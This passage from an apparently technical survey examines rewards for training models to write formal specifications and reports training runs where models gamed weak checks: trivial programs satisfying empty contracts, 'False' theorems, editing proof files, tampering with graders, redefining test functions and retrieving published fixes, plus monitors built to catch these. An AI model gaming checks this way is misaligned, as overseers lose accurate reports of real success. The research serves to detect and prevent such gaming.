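| Model | Correctness before | Correctness after | Rejection before | Rejection after |
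|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 53.9% | 31.6% | 69.8% |
| 14B | 58.1% | 64.8% | 19.0% | 66.4% |
| 32B | 77.0% | 90.5% | 23.9% | 45.6% |

The 7B model learned to reject far more faulty programs but barely improved at accepting correct ones, even though every training example had perfect correctness. This is probably because fine-tuning shows a model good examples but never penalises its mistakes. Reinforcement learning with a verification stage does penalise them, which is a reason to use verdicts as a reward as well as a filter.

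As with SpecRL, the faulty programs in the evaluation resemble those in the training data because the researchers made both by introducing small bugs. A more independent task was to judge whether programs were correct, given a mix of reference solutions and faulty programs that people had submitted. With help from its assertions, the 7B model's score rose from 0.236 to 0.307 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This gain was far smaller than the increase in rejection.

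### Training in other verification languages

Much of the other training work from 2026 rewards proofs and supplies the specification as part of the task. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to fix Verus programs that the verifier rejected. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies a similar method to a 7B model in Dafny, with 618 prompts for training and 265 for validation. Both need an existing specification that is worth proving.

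Data pipelines can supply specifications in bulk. Huang and colleagues report that their pipeline in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) produced 6.9 million verified Rust programs. For C, *AutoACSL* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes a specification, a verifier checks it against the code, and the model revises it. The loop can end successfully once the verifier has proved every obligation, which could happen even if the postcondition is empty. Negative tests would take little work to add before using such specifications as training data.

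## Audits of test-based checks on benchmarks

Several benchmark studies run tests on model-written specifications and compare the verdicts with proofs, model judges or deliberately planted faults. This measures a test suite's error rate more directly than training results do. But none of these studies trains a model on the verdicts, and the models that wrote the specifications were never rewarded for passing these particular tests, so an audit measures roughly the error rate at the start of a training run. That rate may be a poor guide to the rest of the run, since Egashira and colleagues found that a flawed checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly.

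### Codeforces problems with adversarial tests

Agarwal and colleagues selected 581 problems for Verus-SpecGym from about 10,000 on Codeforces. Every selected problem has at least five tests of each of the four kinds, and the negative tests come mainly from contestants' hacks of each other's programs.

One of the problems gives a list of stick lengths and asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. A hack for this problem might contain the word "hello" where a number belongs. The researchers discard such inputs because any parser would reject them before they reached the specification. A hack with a stick of length −1, or with no two sticks of equal length, is well formed but breaks the problem's rules, so it becomes an invalid-input test.

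When a hack's input is allowed, the rival program's wrong answer can also be used in a test. Suppose the sticks are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 8, and the program chooses 2, 2, 8 and 8. That rectangle scores 25, but 1, 1, 2 and 2 would get a lower, better score of 18, so Codeforces rejects the answer, and the input and answer together become a wrong-output test. A test like this would expose the flaw in the specification from gpt5.3-codex, which required a valid rectangle but not the best one.

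Six models worked on the problems as agents, with limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of their specifications passed every test and how many would have passed if the suite had contained only valid inputs and correct outputs.

| Model | Passes positive tests | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
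| kimi-k2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| deepseek-v4pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| glm-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

These scores date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The effect of the negative tests is more likely to last than the scores themselves. About one in four of the Codex specifications that passed every positive test failed a negative one, so a reward without negative tests would have given them full marks. Adding the negative tests also lowers some models' scores much more than others'. Codex trails gemini-3.1pro by 6 points on positive tests alone and by 20 on the full suite.

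Another Codex failure shows that detecting a faulty specification can depend on a few tests. The task was to divide a range of integers into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. The specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted the pair (3, 6). Two hacks exposed the mistake, and in both, the rival program had divided the numbers from 3 to 6 into (3, 6) and (4, 5). A wrong answer that paired 4 with 6 would not have exposed it, because the specification already rejected that pair.

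Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many tests they needed. If a specification passes $P$ of the $T$ tests of one kind, a random selection of $k$ tests exposes it with probability

$$1 - \binom{P}{k} \Big/ \binom{T}{k}$$

A specification that fails 5 of 55 wrong-output tests has a 65% chance of failing at least one of 10 selected at random. If it fails only one of the 55, the chance is 18%. For most kinds of test, the first few dozen caught nearly everything the full suite caught. More tests were needed for right outputs, and for some models the number of failures caught kept rising until about 50 to 75 tests.

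The calculation covers only specifications that fail the full suite, so it leaves out faults that none of the tests expose. The flat part of the curve is therefore good evidence that more tests of the same sort would add little, but much weaker evidence that few faults remain.

Codex attempted the whole benchmark three times. Its specifications passed on all three attempts for 202 problems and at least once for 439, so 237 problems (41%) had a mix of successes and failures. GRPO needs such a mix, so even an all-or-nothing reward could teach a model of this strength something on many contest problems. With that reward, three attempts would have given it no training signal on the 142 problems it never solved.

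The researchers also checked whether Codex had failed to understand the problems. They asked it for Python solutions to 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification and every input has one right output. It solved 153 (82%), so most of these wrong specifications probably don't come from an inability to solve the problem. But Codex can write a working program without knowing which inputs are forbidden, whereas a specification has to state this, so the result doesn't show that it understood everything the specification needed.

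### Tests and model judges

A trainer without tests could ask a model whether a specification matches the description. Agarwal and colleagues tried this by having gpt5.3-codex judge its own specifications, given the problem statement and a few official tests. It accepted 49 (26%) of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed at least one test, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. Some of the 26 rejected specifications may have faults that the tests missed, but the comparison can't reveal this because it uses the tests to define correctness.

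If the judge's verdicts were used as a reward, its true acceptance rate would exceed its false acceptance rate by about 0.67. In Rad and colleagues' model of noisy rewards, that gap would be enough for steady improvement. However, the model assumes random errors, and a judge that overlooks a missing clause once may well overlook it every time.

Newer judges do better, at least on easier material. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,234 pairs, each with a plain-language requirement and a formal statement in Dafny or one of three proof assistants. They made most of the faulty pairs by altering correct ones. About a third of the pairs contain a harmless rewrite of the formal statement, so a judge can't score well just by detecting edits. A judge's score is the average of the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. By that measure,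 the Codex judge would score 83% on the Codeforces problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the requirement and the formal statement in a single call, scored between 80% and 84% depending on the language. The best single-call judge, gemini-3.7-flash, scored between 91% and 95%. Sonnet's score rose to between 88% and 93% when a model first translated the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and Sonnet then compared the translation with the requirement. Hiding the requirement from the translating model seems to matter, because the judge rejected fewer faulty statements when that model could see it. But stronger judges gained less from the translation, and a related version of the method gave gemini-3.7-flash little or no advantage over a single call with the same guidance.

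These scores probably overstate how well the judges would do on contest specifications. In two of the four languages, over 80% of the faulty statements simply negate the correct one, which is much easier to spot than a missing optimality condition. The Dafny part, where gemini-3.7-flash scored 91%, is a better comparison because all 182 faulty pairs still pass the verifier. It would be reasonable to expect a current judge to miss fewer than 26% of the faults in Verus-SpecGym, but the *claimcheck* results don't establish how many fewer.

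Judges can also read specifications that a computer cannot run, so judges and tests miss somewhat different errors. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combined a model's review of Lean statements with numerical checks and checks for vacuous statements. On three labelled datasets, the combination accepted a smaller share of incorrect statements than any other method they evaluated. This suggests supplementing a test-based reward with a judge, particularly for clauses that tests can't check.

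### More random tests, or better ones

When Ye and colleagues' evaluator for VERINA finds no general proof, it runs tests, using random values for any variables that the concrete tests leave unspecified. If it finds no counterexample, it returns "might hold" when the tests pass and "unknown" when they are inconclusive.

To see how much the random tests contribute, the researchers varied their number and evaluated specifications from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

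| Random tests | "Might hold" because of random tests | Counterexample found | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 5.7% | 21.3% | 7.2% |

Going from 10 to 100 random tests settled about a third of the unknown cases, and further increases settled almost none of the rest. Nearly all of the newly settled cases became "might hold", so the extra tests mostly led the evaluator to accept more specifications. The share with a counterexample rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

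The experiment left the concrete tests unchanged, with a median of 5 positive and 12 negative per task. A much larger share of the verdicts depended on these tests, since 38.7% of the specifications were accepted based on concrete tests alone. The results show that 1,000 random tests are enough for this evaluator, but not whether 17 concrete tests are enough for a task.

Proof contributed little because the provers of 2025 were weak. They proved at most 3.7% of any model's specifications faithful, while testing accepted 51.0% of o4-mini's. Testing also accepted every specification that was proved faithful. The researchers inspected 20 specifications that testing had accepted but the provers had failed to prove, and all 20 were right. Finding no errors in a random sample of 20 is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

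Unknown verdicts could become more of a problem as models improve. Ye and colleagues observed that more capable models often wrote postconditions with more complicated logic, which led to more unknown verdicts. If a trainer counts these as failures, the reward will partly penalize sophisticated postconditions. The best specification score in the original study, 52.3% for OpenAI's o3, is now mostly of historical interest.

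### Faults that tests catch and faults they miss

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares tests with proofs on a much larger scale. It used suites of about 15 tests per task to check 7,081 model-written specifications that had already passed the Verus verifier. The tests revealed a problem in 1,672 of them (23.6%). Another 4,749 passed every test, and Verus could prove 63.2% of these equivalent to the reference specification.

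The other 36.8% may still be correct, because Verus may have failed to find a proof that exists, and some of the checks compare postconditions even on inputs that neither specification allows. So if the references are right, between zero and 37% of the specifications that passed are wrong. This range is too wide to be very informative, which is presumably why the researchers also ran a second experiment with known faults.

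For that experiment, they started with generated specifications that were provably equivalent to the reference and passed all the tests, then changed one clause in each. They kept a change only if Verus still verified the program and also proved that the clause had become stronger or weaker. This produced 943 faulty specifications.

| Fault | Number | Caught by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | 394 | 391 |
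| Precondition too weak | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too weak | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition too strong | 72 | 0 |

Overly strong preconditions are easy to catch because they usually exclude some ordinary input. Catching an overly weak clause depends on having the right negative test, and an invalid input is most useful when it breaks exactly one rule. One task required $N > 0$ and an array of length $N$. When the researchers deleted the first condition, the specification accepted inputs with $N = 0$. But every invalid input in the suite also broke another condition, so the specification still rejected them all and the tests did not detect the fault.

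Some suites have very few negative tests. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses an average of 756 positive and 10 negative tests for each of 164 Python problems. If a trainer pooled these tests into one accuracy rate, a specification that accepted everything would score almost 99%.

The zero in the last row of the table has a different cause. The correct outputs in the suites come from running a reference program, and a changed specification stayed in the experiment only if Verus proved that the program still satisfied it. If the reference program behaves the same as the program Verus checked, every correct output in the suite must also satisfy the stronger postcondition. Adding more inputs would not help, because the suite would need a correct output other than the one the reference program gives.

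In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) include a small example with such answers, where the task is to return any integer $y$ greater than a given integer $x$. They wrote several specifications by hand and tested them with $x$ equal to −1, 0 and 1. For each input, the tests use $x+1$ and $x+2$ as right outputs and $x$ and $x-1$ as wrong outputs.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
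|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | $y > x$ | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| true | $y \ge x$ | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| true | $y = x + 1$ | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| $x > 0$ | $y > x$ | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| false | $y > x$ | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The postcondition $y = x + 1$ is too strong, and the tests catch it because they include $x + 2$ as another right output. If the right outputs had all come from a program that returns $x + 1$, the postcondition would have received full marks. The reward that Huang and colleagues used in SpecRL has this gap, since it combines verification against one program with tests on wrong outputs. Codeforces hacks partly close the gap because programs that survive a hack can contribute different acceptable answers. In Verus-SpecGym, 92 of the 581 problems have more than one right output for some inputs.

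The last specification in the table gets perfect scores for its postcondition, but its precondition accepts none of the inputs the user needs. It shows that no number of output tests can reveal a useless precondition if the evaluator scores the postcondition separately. The suites in Verus-SpecGym and VerusEval would catch the mistake because both contain valid inputs that the precondition must accept. The example is artificial, and Nair and colleagues say that it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

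### Failures that come from the checks themselves

A test can also report a failure when the specification is correct. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 Lean tasks, 189 from the VERINA benchmark and 161 from the CLEVER benchmark, using four pipelines that combined prompts, output formats and repair steps in different ways. Only the VERINA tasks had usable test results. Of the 756 attempts at those tasks, the evaluator recorded 185 passes and 469 failures, and had no result for the other 102.

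The researchers reviewed the 469 recorded failures and confirmed none as a mistake by the model. Of these, 357 (76%) contained an explicit error from the test harness, the code that inserts a specification into each test and runs it. For the other 112, the researchers did not have enough evidence to confirm a fault in the specification.

| Pipeline | Passed | Harness error | Unresolved | No result |
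|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 0 | 165 | 0 | 24 |
| CLEVER | 95 | 11 | 59 | 24 |
| Direct prompt | 29 | 127 | 9 | 24 |
| LeanAide | 61 | 54 | 44 | 30 |

The same model wrote all of these specifications, yet the number of passes ranges from 0 to 95. With the VERINA pipeline, 173 of the 189 specifications passed Lean's type checker, but every one that reached the tests produced a harness error. The harness had not consistently preserved the precondition and postcondition when it extracted them from the model's output.

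In one example of such an error, the model had to specify a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers and returns the result in ascending order. Its specification required the output to contain no duplicates, to be strictly ascending, and to have the same members as the input, which describes the task correctly. For the input [5, 2, 2, 5], it rules out [2, 2, 5], which repeats the 2. But Lean couldn't find a decision procedure for the statements that the tests produced, so the evaluator recorded the specification as accepting 0 of 5 right outputs and rejecting 0 of 15 wrong ones.

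If these verdicts were used as a reward based on the pooled agreement rate, this specification would earn 0. The postcondition "false" would agree with the 15 negative labels and earn 0.75, and "true" would earn 0.25. Training would favour either useless specification over the faithful one. Using the lower of the acceptance and rejection rates instead would give both useless specifications 0, but the faithful one would still earn 0 as well.

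The effect on a whole training run would depend on how the errors are distributed across attempts. If every attempt at a task triggers one, as with the VERINA pipeline, all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, which only wastes computing time. If only some attempts trigger an error, the model learns to write in whatever form the harness can handle. This might be fine for the deduplication task, because the reference specification describes the same lists in different terms. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that false rejections mostly delayed learning, because models found a way around them. It is more worrying when a requirement is hard to state in a runnable form, because a model could then get a higher reward by leaving it out, unless a negative test depends on it.

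Faulty reference specifications can cause false failures too. One CLEVER reference was supposed to define the area of a triangle, but a misplaced condition means it constrains the result only when the base is zero. It would accept 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. The model's specification required the correct answer, 3, so a comparison with the reference would count it as different. In VerusEval, Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references out of 762 and judged 36 of them probably defective. Eleven generated specifications had failed the comparison with one of these references, and 10 became provably equivalent once the researchers restored the reference's missing guarantee.

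Nair and colleagues revised their evaluator to withhold a score when a specification doesn't compile or Lean finds no decision procedure. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a model in training could exploit it. A trainer could instead keep scoring these cases as zero and check for harness errors beforehand by running specifications known to be good. That check would have exposed a serious problem here. All 189 VERINA references compile in their original Lean environment, but only 145 compiled in the form and environment that the researchers used to compare specifications across benchmarks.

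## Training runs in which models exploited weak checks

Several groups have described training runs in which a model learned to exploit a weak check. Most of them noticed something odd in one run and traced the cause. Their reports are therefore good evidence that a failure happens and of how it works, but they seldom show how often it happens.

### Programs that satisfied a useless contract

The case closest to formal specifications comes from Max Tan's MIT thesis of May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a 7B Qwen model to complete Dafny programs. Each prompt contained a programming problem in English, a formal specification, sometimes helper functions, and a method whose body the model had to write. The specifications came with the dataset, which other researchers had derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

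The reward was 1 if the program verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It was 0 if the model had changed the precondition or postcondition, or had switched verification off with a statement such as `assume false`.

| Point in training | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not measured | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The 0.581 is an average reward that includes partial credit for compiling, so it isn't quite a pass rate. But even if every failed program compiled, at least 53% of the validation programs must have verified. The fall to 0.539 while the training reward kept rising looks like overfitting, as Tan says.

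A rise from almost nothing to more than half is impressive for such a small model. To find the cause, Tan read the model's answers to five validation prompts, logged at every checkpoint. The answers had become short, and they hardly changed between checkpoints.

One of the five problems, Cowbell Packing, takes two integers and a list of integers and asks for a number. Its postcondition required only that the number not be negative. Without the method's header and precondition, the contract and the model's answer were:

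```
ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

This verifies, and it returns 0 whatever the input. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification relied on a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{ result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b); }
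```

Tan calls both of these specification hacking, meaning that the model earns its reward by exploiting a specification that fails to set the intended task. The cowbell program is wrong, and its proof would mislead anyone who relied on it. The farm program returns exactly what its specification requires, and a human programmer might well have written it, but the model earned full reward without having to work out the solution. Declaring the helper as a ghost function would have made Dafny reject the call in compiled code, although the model could still have copied the formula.

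Tan also noticed a milder problem, in which the model drifted toward templates that compiled reliably, since these earned a reward of 0.1 even when they could not pass verification.

The thesis defines a stricter measure of success that counts a verified program only if the specification is intact and the model has not bypassed the verifier. Both programs above would pass it, because the verifier's result was correct in each case and the problem was in the specification or in what the specification revealed.

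Five prompts out of 265 are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate what share of the 0.581 came from it. Tan describes the analysis as diagnostic, not exhaustive. Running the verified programs on ordinary tests for the same problems would have given a better estimate, since a program that always returns 0 would fail almost immediately.

Testing the specification would have helped even earlier. The cowbell postcondition accepts every non-negative answer, so it would fail any test that checks whether it rejects a wrong, non-negative number. A trainer could run such tests on a whole dataset before using it for proof-based training. The tests would not flag the farm specification, because it accepts only the right answer.

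The risk is probably greater when a model writes the specification itself. Tan could compare each answer with the original contract and give zero reward to any that had changed it. When a model writes its own contract, there is no original to compare it with, and the model can produce a weak contract even if the data contains none. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that could earn reward through verification wrote weak specifications.

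### Filtering the specifications

Tan responded by cleaning the data. The first tasks came from a benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks from several sources. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification expressed the problem, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and that gave away at most a little of the solution.

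The filter kept only 196 of the benchmark's 677 APPS tasks (29%), compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. This is the thesis's closest measure of how common bad specifications were in the data used for the first run. The measure is rough because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy, and because a model judge sometimes accepts bad specifications and rejects good ones.

The 7B model did much worse on the filtered tasks. Its validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting can't explain the decline. Tan interprets the low rewards as a more accurate signal. That seems partly right, but the mix of problems and the required answer format had also changed.

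The last score, 0.097, could have been earned without a single verified program. If nearly all of the model's programs compiled and none verified, the average reward would be just under 0.1. The model may therefore have learned to earn only the partial credit for compiling.

There is also a more general reason why clean data is harder to learn from. GRPO needs groups with a mix of successes and failures, and hard tasks produce fewer of them. If each of eight attempts verifies with probability $p$, and the reward depends only on verification, the chance of a mixed group is

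$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% when $p$ is 50%, but only 15% when $p$ is 2%. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more valid but also made it harder for the algorithm to identify which attempts to reinforce.

In a final experiment on the filtered tasks, Tan trained a 30B model that could make up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after a failed attempt. The share of validation tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. This is a fairer comparison than the one in the thesis's abstract, which reports a rise in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward on a single attempt, so the model, the number of attempts and the measure all differ.

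The error messages seem to have helped less than one would expect. Of 90 successful validation episodes in the logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often replaced its program with a nearly empty one. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first attempts.

So filtering doesn't prevent learning, at least for a model that can solve some of the remaining tasks. It is less clear whether filtering stopped the exploits, because the filter let some leakage through and depended entirely on one model's ratings. A second filter based on tests would catch some of the weak contracts that a judge overlooks.

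*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) provides further evidence for filtering software tasks that use tests as the reward. The team built a judge that explores each task's code and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required the program to reproduce a typo. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

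The judge was better at spotting unclear instructions than mismatched tests. In its best configuration, it was correct about 76% of the time when it labelled a task's tests as matching the instructions, and it recognised 87% of the tasks whose tests did match. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a trainer who keeps unsolved tasks because they seem usefully hard may be keeping faulty ones.

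### Tests too weak to teach anything

Weak checks can spoil a training run even when the model does nothing recognisable as an exploit. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B coding model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset whose tests let many wrong programs through. The average reward soon approached 1, so GRPO's advantages were close to zero and the model barely changed.

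The researchers then removed problems that were too easy or had too few tests, and finally replaced the tests on the problems that remained.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| 10,000 random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| Filtered problems, original tests | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| Filtered problems, new tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |

The paper says the filtered run still scored below the starting model, but that run is half a point higher in the reported scores. The differences are small, and repeating the runs might change some of the rankings. The results suggest that weak tests made the training mostly ineffective but, as in Zhang's experiment with leaky suites, did little harm.

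The trained model did not influence which outputs the new tests treated as correct. A language model wrote one program to generate inputs and another to check that each input obeyed the problem's rules, and a trusted reference solution supplied the expected outputs. With the strongest test-writing model, about 20 selected tests per problem caught 94.7% of a set of deliberately wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for the original tests in TACO, a dataset of contest problems.

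Ye, Liu and colleagues also trained four models on TACO with each set of tests. The new tests raised every model's average across three benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 points, calculated from the individual benchmark scores. This is modest but consistent evidence for using independent tests checked against wrong programs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) likewise requires a suite to accept the reference solution and expose plausible wrong ones.

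This failure applies to specifications too, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Tests whose wrong outputs are too easy to reject would waste a training run in the same way. An average reward close to 1 early in training is a reason to suspect the tests.

### Models that found the answers

In a typical training task, a coding agent gets a copy of a software project from just before somebody fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several known exploits in tasks like these, including deleting or changing tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a code that signals success.

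Recent reports from developers mostly describe a simpler exploit, in which the agent finds the published fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's model, gives the example of an agent that was asked to repair the plotting library Matplotlib. It downloaded the latest version and inspected the corrected file. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that recovered a fix from a project's version history or copied a finished function from a leftover build folder.

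Both project teams responded by deleting the parts of the version history that revealed the fix. The Maco-RL team also removed build files and duplicate copies of the code. To stop agents from changing the checks, the team isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring.

The Qwen Team also measured how much these shortcuts helped. After removing later history and cutting off network access for tasks that didn't need it, the team reviewed the training attempts of a model called Qwen-Turbo.

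| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that involved tampering or fitting to visible tests passed less often than average. This is some evidence that hidden tests and protected graders work, although agents might try these exploits mainly on tasks they would have failed anyway. Retrieving a solution still worked, and cleaning the environment in advance had not prevented it.

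The team therefore added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network access and edits, and reduced the reward for known shortcuts. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list. The next table compares results for models trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three benchmarks of real software bugs.

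| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed using a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher total pass rate, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen it, even though it solved far fewer problems legitimately. The 0.56% figure may be too low, because a shortcut that the monitor misses counts as a legitimate solution. But the large rise in the first row would be hard to explain if the model had only learned to hide its shortcuts.

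This is also the best available evidence for refreshing a check during training, although the team refreshed the monitor rather than the tests. Evidence on regularly replacing the tests is harder to find. Some projects keep tests out of the agent's reach. The grader in *FrogNano* (2026) discards the agent's changes to test files and then runs a hidden set of tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the withheld ones may have been written to fit the visible tests.

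It is less clear how much of this applies to specifications. The SpecRL models could not look anything up, because they wrote each answer in one go and had no files to search. An agent that writes specifications inside a real project could. If it copied a reference specification it found, the copy would be faithful, but the reward would reinforce searching. Finding the tests would be worse, because the agent could then just list their answers. Leaving the tests out of the prompt does not prevent this if the agent can open the folder that contains them.

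Exploiting a reward may also affect behaviour outside the training task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites earlier findings that models progressed from simple exploits to complex ones, and that some became more broadly misaligned. The measurements from Alibaba and Meituan concern performance on coding and proof tasks, so they don't show whether this happened. It is also unclear whether weak specifications would have this effect. A model that returns 0 when the contract asks for any non-negative number has broken no explicit rule, which might affect what it learns.

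### Models that control the statement or its surroundings

FormaRL trained a model to write Lean statements of mathematical problems. It is the closest case to a model that writes its own specification. Huang, Jin and colleagues also removed the two parts of its reward, the syntax check and the model judge, one at a time.

When trained without the judge, the model quickly learned to give the same irrelevant statement for every problem. In the published example, the whole theorem was "False". Lean accepted the syntax of 100% of the model's statements, but the judge rated none of them consistent with the problem. When trained without the syntax check, the model copied the English problem into its answer. The judge accepted about 75% of these answers, while Lean accepted fewer than 0.3%. Each check worked reasonably well for its own purpose, but neither was much use alone.

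The same thing can happen when a model controls the tests. In a coding environment built by Wong and colleagues, a 4B model could redefine the function that ran its tests, and it ended up exploiting this in all ten unmonitored runs on the harder problems. This is a strong argument for getting the tests, or at least the labels, from a source other than the trained model.

A model can also exploit a weak check by leaving the theorem statement unchanged and editing the rest of the file. Meituan's report on *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to prove theorems in Lean, whose pass rate on the training problems rose sharply around step 80. The reward checked that the file compiled and that the theorem's text was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file, including definitions and commands that affected how Lean read the theorem. The team wrote a stricter checker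 that inspected the structure of the whole proof file, then resumed training from step 80.

| Checks passed, out of 1,024 proofs | Exploiting model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original checks | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Original checks and new checker | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

About seven in ten of the exploiting model's apparent successes were fake. Retraining lowered the apparent success rate and raised the real one, much as the monitor did for Qwen-Turbo, but 203 of the retrained model's proofs still passed the original checks and failed the new one.

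The fault in this case was in the checking pipeline, not the theorems. A model that writes specifications would have more room for the same trick, because it usually needs to define its own helper predicates. It could define "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted, and the postcondition would still look right at a glance. Labelled tests offer some protection because they run the specification with the definition the model wrote. If that specification accepted even one unsorted output labelled as wrong, the test would expose the bad definition.

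People can also catch such exploits by reading the outputs. Huang, Jin and colleagues manually reviewed 100 samples from their trained model and 100 from an earlier model that had not been trained with their reward. The reviewers accepted 38.8% of the trained model's samples, and a model judge accepted 50.4%. For the earlier model, the reviewers accepted 25.0% and the judge 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both models, and the researchers conclude there is no evidence of reward hacking.

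That comparison is sensible because a model that had learned to fool its judge should show a wider gap. But it used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, while most of the training used DeepSeek-V3, so an exploit that worked only on DeepSeek-V3 might not have widened the gap. Comparing the reviewers with the judge that assigned the rewards would have been more convincing.

Even a small review of this kind can catch common exploits. By the same calculation as for random tests, an exploit in 3% of a model's answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred samples, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

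## Rewards from full formal proofs compared

A proof about a specification can establish at least four different things, and each can hold for a useless specification. Proofs are therefore not an obvious replacement for a test-based reward, even though they cover inputs that no test includes.

| What the proof establishes | What it guarantees | What it needs | How it can hold emptily |
|---|---|---|---|
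| The program meets the model's specification | the specification accepts the program's output on every allowed input | a program, and usually hints such as loop invariants | postcondition "true", or precondition "false" |
| The model's specification implies a reference | it is at least as demanding as the reference | a reference specification | postcondition "false", or a reference that requires nothing |
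| The model's specification is equivalent to a reference | it is neither weaker nor stronger than the reference | a reference specification | no program can satisfy either specification |
| The code and the specification determine each other | the specification allows only the program's output for each allowed input | a program | precondition "false", or a specification that restates wrong code |

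The weak specification of Max requires a non-empty array and a result at least as large as every element. Of these four proofs, only the proof that the program meets the specification would succeed. The weak specification doesn't imply the full specification or determine the program's output, since it allows 100 as well as 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

### Verification and implication

The clearest evidence on rewarding verification alone comes from *Re:Form*, which appeared in 2025 and in a journal version in 2026. The researchers trained five Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to add specifications to Dafny programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the reference specifications and Dafny had verified them, but nobody had reviewed each one by hand. After supervised fine-tuning, the models trained with GRPO on 4,500 programs, using up to three rewards:

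- The syntax reward requires the answer to compile.
- The verification reward requires Dafny to prove that the program meets the model's specification.
- The implication reward, which the paper calls the subset reward, requires Dafny to prove that the model's specification is at least as strong as the reference.

If the model writes precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, and the reference has $P^*$ and $Q^*$, the implication reward depends on two statements:

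$$P^* \Rightarrow P \qquad\qquad P^* \Rightarrow (Q \Rightarrow Q^*)$$

The left-hand statement means that the model's specification allows every input the reference allows. The right-hand one means that, on those inputs, the model's specification rejects every output the reference rejects.

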